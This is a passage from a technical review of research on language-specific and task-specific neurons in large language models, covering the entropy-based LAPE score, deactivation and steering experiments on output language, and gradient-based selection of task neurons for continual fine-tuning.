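In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) looked for the feed-forward neurons responsible for each language by measuring how often every neuron fires on text in that language. Leng and Xiong later extended the idea from languages to tasks. The ranking takes little compute because it needs no gradients or trial interventions. But Guo and colleagues' proof covers scores of this kind, so the evidence for language neurons has to come from experiments that change them.

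### The entropy score

Tang and colleagues ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through several base models, meaning models without instruction tuning. The languages were English, Simplified Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese. For neuron $j$ and language $k$, they recorded the share of tokens on which the neuron fires:

$$p_j^k = \Pr\big(\text{SiLU}(x\cdot g_j) > 0 \;\big|\; \text{text in language } k\big).$$

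SiLU is positive exactly when its input is positive, so in a gated block a neuron's score depends only on the sign of its gate projection. The up projection and the size of the activation do not affect it.

They then divided each rate by the sum over all languages and took the entropy of the result, which they call language activation probability entropy, or LAPE:

$$q_j^k = \frac{p_j^k}{\sum_m p_j^m}, \qquad \text{LAPE}(j) = -\sum_k q_j^k \log q_j^k.$$

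A low value means the neuron fires mostly in one or two languages. Tang and colleagues kept the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest values. They assigned a neuron to language $k$ only if $p_j^k$ also exceeded the 95th percentile of all firing rates in the model, which was 0.515 in LLaMA-2 70B.

Three invented neurons and three languages show why the method needs both steps.

| Firing rates | After normalisation | Entropy (nats) | Result |
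|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.909, 0.045, 0.045 | 0.37 | Specific to the first language |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.10 | Entropy too high |
| 0.006, 0.0003, 0.0003 | 0.909, 0.045, 0.045 | 0.37 | Fails the threshold |

The first and third neurons have the same entropy because normalisation removes the overall rate. But the third fires on only six tokens in a thousand even in the language where it fires most often, so it can't contribute much to most text in that language. The threshold would also exclude a neuron that fires only on French articles, perhaps on a tenth of all French tokens. The method therefore tends to select neurons that respond to a language or its script in general rather than neurons for particular words.

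*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a neuron that fires equally often in two languages and never in the other five can count as specific to both. Its entropy is 0.69, well below the maximum of 1.95 for seven languages.

Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, object that the score depends on which languages the researcher includes. Suppose the first neuron in the table fires most often on Spanish and also fires on 60 percent of Portuguese tokens. Adding Portuguese to the set raises the neuron's entropy from 0.37 to 0.88 without any change in the neuron itself.

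The method is easy to apply to other material. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applied it to programming languages, with thresholds of 0.531 in CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 in Llama 3.1 8B.

### How many neurons, and in which layers

Tang and colleagues selected 1 percent of the 2.29 million neurons in LLaMA-2 70B as language-specific, so their cutoff determined the total of about 23,000. The split between languages is more informative, because English has only 836 neurons while the other six languages each have between 4,980 and 6,154, with Spanish having the most. These counts add up to about 34,500, so a selected neuron belongs to 1.5 languages on average. Chinese and Japanese share about a quarter of their neurons, probably because they share characters.

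English made up almost 90 percent of LLaMA-2's training text, and Tang and colleagues speculate that a dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own. The pattern also holds in BLOOM 7B, whose training text was more balanced. English made up a third of that text and has about 450 language-specific neurons, while Indonesian made up 1.4 percent and has about 2,800.

Language-specific neurons cluster in the bottom and top layers of LLaMA-2 70B. The second of its 80 layers has about 7,000, a fifth of the total, counting a neuron once for each language it is specific to. Layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and the last four have more than 1,000 each. Tang and colleagues compared this distribution with the similarity between hidden states for the same question in different languages, which is low at both ends of the network and high in the middle. They infer that the bottom layers convert each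 language into a shared representation and the top layers convert that representation back into words of one language.

This account's claim about the bottom layers doesn't fit BLOOM, where the first nine of 30 layers contain at most five language neurons and the count rises steeply towards the end. Newer models look more like BLOOM. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) computed the score for 21 languages in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and two sizes of Aya-Expanse, a multilingual model. In Llama-3.1, most of the neurons were in layers 17 to 28 of 32, with only small groups near the bottom. The training data or the architecture may explain this pattern, but Gurgurov and colleagues didn't test either.

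In their counts, Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons in Llama-3.1, about two thirds of each language's set, while languages in non-Latin scripts overlapped little with those in Latin script. At the 1 percent cutoff, Tibetan had 1,492 language-specific neurons and English had 61.

### Does deactivation hurt only one language?

Tang and colleagues first zeroed each language's neurons in LLaMA-2 7B and measured perplexity on a million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. They compared their score with three other ways to choose 1 percent of the neurons or parameters, and with random choice:

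- neurons that fire on more than 95 percent of a language's tokens
- neurons with low entropy across languages in their mean activation, instead of their firing rate
- parameters that change little during instruction tuning in one or two languages but a lot in others.

When Tang and colleagues chose neurons by the entropy score, perplexity rose mainly in the language whose neurons they had zeroed. When they used mean activations instead, zeroing one language's neurons could harm another language (zeroing the Indonesian neurons harmed Spanish, for example). The other methods showed no clear pattern by language. They conclude that the effect on other languages is "negligible", although they note exceptions for related languages, such as French and Spanish or Chinese and Japanese.

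Their second experiment doesn't support that conclusion. They had LLaMA-2 70B answer open-ended questions in six languages, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10. Zeroing the French neurons lowered the rating for French from 4.19 to 2.50, but it also lowered the rating for Spanish from 3.51 to 2.29. The table gives the drops in rating for all six languages, calculated from the published ratings.

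| Neurons zeroed | Loss in that language | Average loss in the other five | Largest loss in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.84 | 0.48 | French, 0.63 |
| French | 1.69 | 0.64 | Spanish, 1.22 |
| Spanish | 1.50 | 0.82 | French, 1.62 |
| Vietnamese | 0.96 | 0.62 | Spanish, 1.02 |
| Indonesian | 1.32 | 0.62 | French, 1.09 |
| Japanese | 1.02 | 0.61 | Chinese, 1.09 |

Every intervention lowered the ratings of every other language, by 0.63 points on average, almost half the average loss in the target language. In three of the six cases, another language lost more points than the target. Part of the reason may be that Japanese started at only 2.86 and had less room to fall. But similarity between languages can't explain why removing Vietnamese neurons lowered the ratings of Spanish answers more than those of Vietnamese answers.

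Zeroing random neurons changed the ratings by −0.17 to +0.26 points, with an average close to zero, so the losses in other languages are not just noise in GPT-4's ratings. However, this control has the same weakness as the one for Dai and colleagues' fact edits, because random neurons are mostly less active than the selected ones. The method selects only neurons that fire on about half of the tokens or more in at least one language.

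Perplexity and ratings probably disagree because small losses can accumulate when the model writes its own answer, but not when it predicts one token at a time from correct text. In one published example of such damage, a model with its Simplified Chinese neurons zeroed was asked about climbing Mount Everest. It answered in Traditional characters, repeated a sentence in English and inserted Latin letters into the mountain's Chinese name.

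### What a firing rate leaves out

The score treats a neuron as silent whenever its gate projection is negative, but SiLU is not zero for negative inputs and falls as low as about −0.28. For example, a gate projection of −1 and an up projection of 5 give an activation of −1.34. A gate projection of 0.01 counts as firing, even though the activation it produces is tiny.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) therefore compares the whole distribution of gate activations. For each neuron and each pair of languages $k$ and $k'$, the method computes the overlap between the two distributions $f^k$ and $f^{k'}$:

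$$S[k,k'] = \int \min\big(f^k(v),\, f^{k'}(v)\big)\,dv.$$

The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they share no values. The method divides the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between the groups is as small as possible. If that overlap is below a threshold, the method assigns the neuron to the language or languages in the smaller group. Suppose a neuron's gate activation lies between −0.25 and −0.15 on English text and between −0.10 and 0 on text in every other language. Its firing rates are all zero, so the entropy score can't be used. But the overlap between English and the other languages is also zero, so the new method selects the neuron for English.

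The tests on Llama-3.1-8B replaced the selected neurons' activations with their average over the other languages. Replacing the activations of the English neurons chosen by entropy did no measurable damage to English. Doing the same to those chosen by distribution raised the average loss on English Wikipedia text by 1.47 nats, which multiplies perplexity by more than four. This casts doubt on the idea that a dominant language needs few neurons. At least in this model, English seems to have important neurons of its own that counting positive activations does not identify.

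Across all seven languages, the new selection method did 4.9 times as much damage to the target language per neuron as the entropy score. That ratio probably overstates its advantage somewhat, because the entropy score selected 4,587 neurons and the new method only 2,972, and the lowest-ranked neurons in a larger set probably add less damage. A fairer comparison gave both methods the same number of neurons and divided the damage in the target languages by the damage elsewhere. By this measure, the new method was 4 to 8 times as selective as the entropy score in Llama-3.1-8B, and 18 to 32 times as selective in the smaller SmolLM3-3B.

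A much simpler correction recovers most of the gain in Llama. It subtracts a multiple of the neuron's highest firing rate from the entropy, so a neuron ranks better if it fires often in some language. Compared with this version, the advantage shrinks to a factor of 1.1 to 1.9 in Llama and 2.6 to 3.5 in SmolLM3.

Chinese is the exception, since the 2026 method's neurons for Chinese alone raised the loss by only 0.01, compared with 0.33 for those selected by the entropy score. But the 232 neurons that the method assigned to both Chinese and Japanese raised the loss by 1.24 for Chinese and 0.92 for Japanese. Intervening on these shared neurons can't affect one language without affecting the other, which fits the drops in Tang and colleagues' ratings.

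### Switching the output language

Changing the language of an answer is a harder test than damaging the model's ability in a language, because the rest of the model still has to work. LLaMA-2 70B often answered non-English questions in the wrong language. Tang and colleagues raised the activations of the neurons for the question's language to their average on text in that language.

| | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
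|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers in the right language | 0.87 → 0.99 | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.81 → 0.93 | 0.60 → 0.97 | 0.40 → 0.99 | 0.79 → 1.00 |
| GPT-4 content score | 4.30 → 4.57 | 4.19 → 4.35 | 3.51 → 4.02 | 3.70 → 3.57 | 4.16 → 4.28 | 2.86 → 2.91 |

The intervention had a large, consistent effect on language, making the model use the right one without an obvious loss of quality. The paper also calls the improvement in content "remarkable", which overstates it. The average score rose by 0.16 points, the Vietnamese score fell, and only the Chinese and Spanish gains exceed the 0.26 points by which deactivating random neurons had changed a score.

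In this experiment, the question already indicated the desired language. Tang and colleagues give one example of the opposite case. They zeroed the Spanish neurons, activated the Chinese ones and asked a question in Spanish about time management. The answer was in Chinese, apart from its first word, "Time".

Gurgurov and colleagues tested this kind of switch on a larger scale. They translated six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", into 21 languages, and tried to make Llama-3.1-8B answer in each of the others. Instead of replacing a neuron's activation with its average in the target language, $b_j$, they added the average to it:

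$$a_j \leftarrow a_j + b_j.$$

They also tried adding the difference between the neuron's average in the target language and its average in the other 20 languages, as in a steering vector. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the target language when they selected the 5 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy.

| Change to the target language's neurons | Alone | With the source language's neurons set to zero |
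|---|---|---|
| Add the average | 43.3% | 55.4% |
| Replace with the average | 32.8% | 42.8% |
| Add the difference of averages | 37.5% | 51.2% |

It was easier to force the model to answer in well-resourced languages such as Chinese, Korean and German than in languages with little training text. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that addition works best because it disturbs the model's internal representations less. A simpler explanation may be that addition is a stronger edit. While the model reads a question in another language, the target language's neurons are mostly silent, so adding their average activation has almost the same effect as replacing their activation with that average. Once the answer has begun in the target language, these neurons fire by themselves, and addition roughly doubles their usual activation. A comparison that also varied the strength of the replacement could separate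 the two explanations.

The classifier checks only the language, so the success rates don't measure whether the answers made sense. Gurgurov and colleagues admit that they haven't studied fluency closely, especially in languages with little data. The comparison also has no random-neuron control.

In another experiment, the researchers gave the model 70 English questions and switched off the neurons of one major language after another. Without the English neurons, some answers came out in Spanish, French or Russian. When the French neurons were also switched off, Russian became the main alternative, and after later steps answers appeared in Arabic, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese. The researchers interpret this as an internal order of "fallback" languages.

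But setting the neurons to zero had not produced the effect. The researchers had to set them to −1 in Llama-3.1 and to −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo. SiLU never falls below −0.28, so neither value can occur at the gate in normal operation. Besides removing the English neurons' contribution, the intervention pushed the hidden state in the opposite direction, to values that the later layers had never received in training. The failure at zero is less surprising given the 2026 finding that neutralising English neurons chosen by entropy does no measurable damage.

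### Do language neurons help with tasks?

If a model understands Hindi less well than English, activating its Hindi neurons might help it perform better in Hindi. Mondal and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo on English examples of a task and evaluating them in other languages. The tasks were XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and XQuAD, which asks for the answer to a question from a passage. During evaluation, they replaced the activations of the target language's neurons with their mean, their 90th percentile, their 10th percentile or zero.

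With the neurons fixed at the mean, Llama's accuracy on XNLI went from 80.5 to 79.5 in Vietnamese, from 75.0 to 75.2 in Hindi and from 70.0 to 70.4 in Urdu. On XQuAD, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 38 to 40 percent in Hindi but fell from 56 to 10 percent in Chinese. Mondal and colleagues suspect that the neurons also help solve the task, and that fixing their values therefore removes information the model needs.

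They also write that zeroing the neurons does little harm to task performance. That is true of XNLI, but their own XQuAD results contradict it for neurons chosen by entropy:

| Exact answers on XQuAD | Llama 3.1, unchanged → zeroed | Mistral Nemo, unchanged → zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 41 → 32 | 39 → 13 |
| Hindi | 38 → 23 | 38 → 22 |
| Chinese | 56 → 33 | 47 → 14 |

The statement does fit the neurons they chose with their own score, which counts how often an activation exceeds a 90th percentile instead of zero. Zeroing those neurons changed the results by at most one point in Llama and five in Mistral. The two scores select largely different neurons, and the choice of score can apparently determine whether an intervention is harmless or severely damaging. With their own score, setting the neurons to their mean gave the best single improvement, from 56 to 61 percent in Chinese,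 but the same edit lowered Hindi from 38 to 34 percent.

Retraining the chosen neurons didn't help either. Accuracy on XNLI stayed within half a point of the original, whether Mondal and colleagues trained the neurons of the source language, the target language or both. Training random neurons gave about the same accuracy. However, the researchers trained the attention layers and the classification head at the same time, so the choice of neurons may have had little further effect.

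Gurgurov and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion. Activating the target language's neurons typically improved their results on translation, question answering and two comprehension tasks, often modestly and at best by 10 to 20 percent. They attribute the difference to their additive edit, wider range of languages and lack of fine-tuning.

The last of these may matter most. Without fine-tuning, Gurgurov and colleagues' Llama-3.1 scored 35.8 percent on XNLI in Vietnamese, 28.9 in Hindi and 13.0 in Urdu. Random guessing among three options would score 33 percent, so the model must often have failed to give a valid answer in Urdu. Intervening on the neurons of nearly every language, including unrelated ones, raised the scores in Hindi and Urdu. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that these neurons serve several functions. It is at least as likely that almost any intervention made the model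 return one of the permitted labels more often. Mondal and colleagues' fine-tuned models already answered correctly 67 to 80 percent of the time, so they had no such easy gain to make, and they hardly improved at all.

### Chat models that keep to the wrong language

Most users talk to instruction-tuned models and can name the language they want, but the model may still answer in another. In *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked whether language neurons help in such cases. They selected neurons by a method of Kojima and colleagues (2024), which had worked better than the entropy score in their preliminary tests. The method uses a neuron's average activation on a text as a score for whether the text is in the target language. It ranks neurons by the average precision of this score, which is 1 if every text in the target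 language produces a higher activation than any other text. Xie and colleagues took the top 1,000 neurons and the bottom 1,000, whose activations are lowest on the target language, and set each to its median activation on text in that language.

They tested four chat models in six languages on open questions and news summaries. Across the 48 combinations, the share of answers in the wrong language fell by an average of about 2.5 percentage points according to the results table, but 0.83 according to the text. The results were uneven. In Japanese, the multilingual model BLOOMZ's share of wrong-language answers fell from 72 to 25 percent on questions and from 85 to 46 percent on summaries. Without these two cases, the average reduction is 0.8 points. Llama-2-Chat 7B wrote all of its Japanese summaries in the wrong language before the intervention and 98 percent after it. On Indonesian summaries,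 BLOOMZ's wrong-language share rose from 13 to 34 percent.

Xie and colleagues looked at the logits to find out why. The intervention nearly always moved Japanese tokens up the ranking, but seldom to first place, and they had the models always choose the top token. Suppose an English word has a probability of 0.90 and a Japanese one 0.02. Multiplying the odds of the Japanese word by ten raises its probability to about 0.17, so the model still writes the English word. Random sampling would let some Japanese tokens through, but a sentence that switches language partway through would be little better.

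The base models in Tang and colleagues' experiments may have been easier to switch because their preference for one language was weaker. Xie and colleagues cite earlier work showing that instruction tuning on English data strengthens a model's tendency to answer in English. The intervention also changed the content of the answers, often even when it failed to switch the language. For Llama-3-8B on Japanese questions, 84 percent of the answers showed no change in language status, but automatic scores for similarity in meaning to the reference answer rose for 19 percent and fell for 18 percent.

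### Dimensions of the hidden state instead of neurons

*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) intervenes on the hidden state instead of on neurons. It builds on the observation that, in Llama-2 13B, the hidden state already corresponds to the right English word around layer 22 of 40, and only a small set of dimensions changes sharply between there and the last layer. The hypothesis is that these dimensions turn a shared meaning into words of a particular language.

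The method needs only 50 sentences. In the version with monolingual data, it averages the hidden states for the target language at an intermediate layer and at the last one, then selects the 400 dimensions with the largest absolute difference. With parallel data, it compares the last-layer averages for the target language and English. During generation, it overwrites the selected dimensions at one layer and leaves the others alone:

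$$h'[i] = \alpha\,\mu[i] \quad \text{for the 400 selected dimensions } i,$$

where $\mu$ is the last-layer average for the target language and $\alpha$ a strength, 0.4 at layer 19 in Llama-2 7B. The 400 dimensions are almost a tenth of that model's hidden state, so the edit is sparse in layers but only moderately sparse in dimensions.

The test prompt asks for a translation of an English sentence "into a target language" without naming the language, so the intervention has to determine it. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference, and the paper computed it only for outputs in the right language.

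| Intervention | Llama-2 7B: right language | BLEU | Llama-2 13B: right language | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kojima and colleagues' neurons | 60.8% | 12.5 | 47.4% | 12.2 |
| Tang and colleagues' neurons | 72.3% | 21.8 | 63.7% | 22.4 |
| 400 dimensions, monolingual | 91.1% | 18.3 | 96.9% | 16.7 |

The dimensions switch the language more reliably, but the entropy-selected neurons yield better translations when the switch succeeds. The paper multiplies the two scores, and by that measure the dimensions are slightly ahead in the 7B model (16.6 against 15.8) and further ahead in the 13B model (16.1 against 14.2). The dimension method's layer and strength came from a search on the same translation task, whereas the neuron methods used their published settings, so the small lead in the 7B model may come from tuning.

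Changing more dimensions in the 7B model raised the success rate but lowered BLEU, presumably because each overwritten value also carried some of the sentence's content. Edits that were too strong produced literal translations, such as a Chinese sentence in which "chain store" became a store with a physical chain.

It is less clear that the dimensions belong to particular languages. Two random sets of 400 dimensions out of 4,096 would share about 39. In Llama-2 7B, Chinese and Japanese share 193, which is consistent with the characters they have in common, but even French and Japanese, the pair with the smallest overlap, share 88. The monolingual version compares layers instead of languages, so it will also select dimensions that grow towards the end of the network for any text. Running the same comparison on English sentences would show how many of the 400 grow regardless of language.

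The paper also tested question answering on MLQA, with the passage and question in English and the intervention meant to produce an answer in German, Spanish or Chinese. In Llama-2 13B, the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 68.2 for English answers without any intervention. Intervening on the monolingual dimensions gave 26.2, and intervening on Tang and colleagues' neurons gave 22.7. Some of the drop comes from the added task of translation rather than damage to the model, because the steered model has to translate an answer that it could otherwise copy from the passage. A better baseline would be the unchanged model prompted to answer in the target language.

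## Task-specific neurons: selection by gradient

A firing rate shows when a neuron is active, but not whether the model's performance depends on it. In *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, Leng and Xiong (2025) looked for neurons that matter for specific tasks, such as sentiment classification and summarisation. They scored each neuron by estimating how much the loss would change without it. Their method computes one gradient per example, while Dai and colleagues computed 20.

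### From the loss to a score

Take one example of a task, and let $L(a)$ be the model's loss on it as a function of neuron $j$'s activation, while the other neurons in the layer keep their values. If the actual activation is $a_j$, a Taylor expansion around it gives the loss after zeroing the neuron:

$$L(0) = L(a_j) - a_j\,L'(a_j) + \tfrac12 a_j^2\,L''(\xi),$$

for some $\xi$ between 0 and $a_j$. Leng and Xiong drop the last term and take the absolute value of the change:

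$$R_j = |L(0) - L(a_j)| \approx \left|a_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_j}\right|.$$

A single backward pass gives the gradient for all 352,256 feed-forward neurons of Llama-2-7b. The 10 percent with the highest scores, about 35,000 neurons, were chosen for each task.

They drop the last term on the grounds that the second and higher derivatives of the activation function tend towards zero. But a neuron's output affects the loss through all the later layers and the softmax, which add their own curvature. Suppose neurons A and B both have an activation of 2, and the current loss is 1.40. The loss is $2.0 - 0.3a$ as a function of A's activation $a$, and $1.38 + 0.5(b-2.2)^2$ as a function of B's activation $b$.

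| Neuron | Gradient | Score | Loss after zeroing | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.3 | 0.6 | 2.00 | 0.6 |
| B | −0.2 | 0.4 | 3.80 | 2.4 |

A ranks above B, although zeroing B does four times as much damage. B's activation is close to the value that minimizes the loss, so the slope there is small. The dropped term is $\tfrac12 \cdot 2^2 \cdot 1 = 2.0$, five times the term that stays. Integrated gradients would recover the full 2.4.

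Leng and Xiong also assume that neurons act independently. However, they zero 35,000 neurons at once, and combined effects can be much larger than individual effects, as in Qin and colleagues' experiment.

### Deactivating and training the chosen neurons

The experiments tested Llama-2-7b and Bloom-7b1 on twelve tasks. Six were classification tasks, with two datasets each for sentiment, paraphrase detection and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). In the other six, the models wrote summaries, questions, or sentences based on given data. Classification was scored by accuracy and generation by Rouge-L, which compares the longest word sequence shared with a reference text.

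The deactivation experiment used a model already fine-tuned on the tasks. The training experiment used the original model, with everything frozen except the chosen neurons. The results for Llama-2-7b are averages over six tasks.

| | Before | Chosen neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deactivation, classification | 87.7 | 76.0 | 84.8 |
| Deactivation, generation | 45.6 | 32.0 | 42.3 |
| Training, classification | 53.3 | 83.2 | 54.8 |
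| Training, generation | 19.8 | 37.0 | 22.5 |

Zeroing the chosen neurons reduced performance about four times as much as zeroing random ones. Bloom showed a similar pattern, with classification falling from 85.7 to 76.2 when the chosen neurons were zeroed and to 83.9 when random ones were. The models still kept most of their ability. Llama's largest loss was on the paraphrase dataset Paws, where it fell from 91.6 to 70.2 percent, still well above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The rest of the network can evidently perform much of the task without these neurons, so "task-specific" can't mean that the task depends on them alone.

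The appendix also shows how each task's neurons affected the other five tasks of the same type. The next table averages those figures.

| Change in points | The task's own neurons | Another task's neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from deactivation, classification | 11.7 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Loss from deactivation, generation | 13.6 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Gain from training, classification | 29.9 | 18.5 | 1.5 |
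| Gain from training, generation | 17.2 | 9.4 | 2.7 |

Zeroing another task's neurons did no more damage, on average, than zeroing random ones. For deactivation, this is better evidence of specificity than Tang and colleagues had for languages. Related tasks were the main exception. Zeroing the Paws neurons lowered the score on QQP, the other paraphrase dataset, by 6.4 points, and zeroing the neurons for one question-writing task lowered the score on the other by 7.5 points. Leng and Xiong didn't report how the classification neurons affect generation, or the reverse, and they didn't measure perplexity on ordinary text.

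The effects of training were much less task-specific. In classification, training another task's neurons gave well over half the gain of training the task's own. Training the neurons for food reviews raised accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, by 30.8 points, while training random neurons lowered it by 0.6.

The score may explain this. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the feed-forward block's output at one token. The gradient for the neuron's output vector $d_j$ is then $a_j g$, and the score is $|a_j\,(d_j\cdot g)|$. Unless $d_j$ is unusually long, a high score requires a large $a_j g$, so gradient descent will change this neuron's output vector quickly. If $a_j$ is zero, the output vector receives no gradient. The method therefore tends to select neurons that are easy to train, whether or not the model already relied on them for the task.

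The random control in the training experiment is suspiciously weak. Training a random ten percent of the neurons, which contain hundreds of millions of weights, left the model at 45.6 percent on QQP and 47.8 percent on Paws. Both tasks have only two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50 percent, and other fine-tuning methods routinely learn such tasks with far fewer weights. A learning rate that suited only the neurons selected by gradient could produce this result, but Leng and Xiong report no tests of other settings.

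In *Does Large Language Model Contain Task-Specific Neurons?*, Song, He and colleagues (2024) inhibited and amplified neurons that they had chosen with a gradient method focused on the most important tokens, and concluded that task-specific neurons do exist. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) examines under what conditions a domain acquires dedicated neurons, and according to its subtitle the deciding factor is the granularity of the training data. This is probably the more useful question, because any ranking of neurons has a top 10 percent, and how task-specific those neurons are is a matter of degree.

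### Overlap and generalisation

Leng and Xiong then asked why training on some tasks helps with others. They trained the model on three classification tasks at once, or on three generation tasks, and varied the share of neurons from 10 to 100 percent. They tested the model on the same three tasks and on six new ones.

Results on the new tasks improved as the share rose, except that training on classification never helped with generation. The overlap between the neurons of the training tasks and those of the test tasks also rose. They define it as

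$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|N_x \cap N_y|}{|N_x \cup N_y|},$$

where $N_x$ combines the neurons of the three training tasks and $N_y$ those of three test tasks. Between classification tasks, it was 20.8 percent at a share of 10 percent and 84.5 percent at a share of 50.

Much of that rise comes from the size of the sets. Two random sets that each contain a share $p$ of all neurons overlap by about $p/(2-p)$, which is 5 percent for $p = 0.1$, 33 percent for $p = 0.5$ and 100 percent for $p = 1$. Sets that combine three tasks are larger, so they would overlap even more by chance.

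Leng and Xiong trained a fixed share of the neurons and varied how many of them belonged to the test tasks, to separate the effect of overlap from that of the number of neurons trained. The table shows the lowest and highest overlap they tried, 10 and 100 percent. The scores without training are averages over the individual tasks.

| Trained on → tested on | No training | 10% of neurons trained | 50% of neurons trained |
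|---|---|---|---|
| Classification → classification | 52.4 | 80.2 → 82.2 | 81.8 → 83.6 |
| Generation → generation | 15.3 | 31.6 → 33.1 | 32.3 → 35.1 |
| Generation → classification | 52.4 | 78.2 → 79.5 | 78.6 → 80.8 |

More overlap helped every time, by 1.3 to 2.8 points. In one case, training 10 percent of the neurons with an overlap of 70 percent scored higher in classification (82.0) than training 30 percent with an overlap of 10 percent (81.4). But overlap explains only a small part of generalisation. With 10 percent of the neurons trained, the model gained 27.8 points in classification at the lowest overlap and 29.8 at the highest.

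The experiment also adds to the doubts about the random control. Leng and Xiong seem to have drawn the trained neurons at random, some from the test tasks' neurons and the rest from elsewhere in the network. At the lowest overlap, the selection should be close to purely random, yet the model reached 80.2 percent on classification tasks it had never trained on. In the earlier experiment, training random neurons on the task itself gave an average of 54.8 percent.

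On the three tasks used for training, classification results peaked with 70 percent of the neurons trained, and generation results peaked with 50 percent. Leng and Xiong attribute the decline beyond those points to interference, in which learning one task changes neurons that another task relies on. When they checked this by training a separate model for each task, results kept improving up to 100 percent. They tried only five percentages, so the peaks are approximate.

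In a last analysis, Leng and Xiong fully fine-tuned six models on one task each and measured the cosine similarity between the weights of that task's neurons and those of a test task's neurons in each model. For classification, the similarity was low in the bottom layers and rose after a certain depth, which they interpret as the point where tasks begin to share knowledge. The similarity correlated with performance on the test task at 0.79 to 0.97. But each correlation uses only six models, three for classification and three for generation, so it may mainly reflect the difference between those two groups. Neurons shared by both tasks also raise the similarity automatically.

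### Learning new tasks without losing old ones

Interference also causes catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a model learns tasks one after another. Leng and Xiong address this with neuron-level continual fine-tuning (NCFT), which updates only the current task's neurons and freezes the rest.

A weighted version, W-NCFT, also rescales the neurons of all tasks learned so far whenever the model answers a question. For a question from task $j$, the neurons of task $k$ get the weight

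$$w_k = \frac{e^{s_{jk}}}{\sum_i e^{s_{ji}}},$$

where $s_{jk}$ is the cosine similarity between the average last-layer hidden states of the two tasks, computed from 1,000 samples each. The user therefore has to know which task a question belongs to. The weights sum to 1, so with eight similar tasks each set of neurons would keep only about an eighth of its strength. That would hardly improve the results, so the actual code may be gentler than the formula.

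The table gives the average accuracy over all tasks after training on the last one. LoRA trains small low-rank matrices on top of frozen weights, and O-LoRA keeps the updates for different tasks orthogonal.

| Method | Four tasks | Eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, one task after another | 47.1 | 34.6 |
| LoRA, one task after another | 53.8 | 47.7 |
| NCFT | 71.3 | 70.0 |
| W-NCFT | 73.3 | 72.0 |
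| O-LoRA | 76.1 | 71.6 |
| A separate model for each task | 77.2 | 84.5 |

NCFT prevents most of the forgetting, but O-LoRA does at least as well. The weighted version, W-NCFT, is 0.4 points ahead of O-LoRA on eight tasks and 2.8 points behind on four. On eight tasks, W-NCFT is still 12.5 points below separate models. One likely reason is that the tasks' neurons overlap, so training on a later task changes neurons that an earlier task uses.

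This experiment lacks a random-neuron control. It needs one because freezing most of the network should limit forgetting no matter which neurons remain trainable. Training a random set of neurons for each task, with no overlap between sets, would show how much the gradient ranking adds.

### Neurons that help and neurons that hinder

Ten percent of a network is a lot to call specific to one task, especially when zeroing a random tenth lowers the score by about 3 points. Leng and Xiong acknowledge that they chose such values from experience and did not analyse them in detail.

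The absolute value in the score causes a separate problem. If zeroing one neuron would raise the loss by 0.6 and zeroing another would lower it by 0.6, both get the same score. Deactivating both or amplifying both may then have no net effect. This matters less for training, because gradient descent finds the right direction for each neuron.

Keeping the sign doesn't fix this. The signed score $a_j\,\partial L/\partial a_j$ equals $d_j \cdot \partial L/\partial d_j$, the rate at which the loss changes when someone scales up the neuron's output vector. At a minimum of the training loss, the average gradient for every weight is zero, so the signed scores average to zero over the training data for every neuron, however important it is. Neuron B in the example is close to this case because nearly all of its importance is in the curvature.

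Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, keep the sign and replace the single gradient with integrated gradients in 16 steps. Their method, NeuronLLM, uses shuffled multiple-choice questions like Chen and colleagues', with four options and three versions of each question. It then attributes the probability of the correct letter $c$ among the four letters,

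$$F = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}+e^{z_C}+e^{z_D}}.$$

A neuron that raises the logits of all four letters equally leaves $F$ unchanged. If the softmax ran over the whole vocabulary, as in Chen and colleagues' method, the same neuron would seem to support the correct answer.

Li and colleagues choose neurons using five example questions per task. They discard neurons that are among the 5,000 most helpful for one example and the 5,000 most harmful for another, then sum each remaining neuron's scores across the examples. The 100 neurons with the highest totals are labelled "good" and the 100 with the lowest "bad". To improve performance, they double the activations of the good neurons and zero those of the bad ones, and to degrade it they do the opposite. They change 100 neurons in total, about 350 times fewer than Leng and Xiong.

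The table shows the relative change in Llama-2-7B's accuracy, averaged over named-entity recognition, phrase chunking, sentiment and commonsense questions.

| Neurons changed (100 in total) | Degrading | Improving |
|---|---|---|
| Good neurons only | 42.1% | 14.3% |
| Bad neurons only | 44.6% | 10.8% |
| Best mixture of the two | 51.4% | 16.7% |
| Chosen by Chen and colleagues' method | 30.3% | 6.8% |
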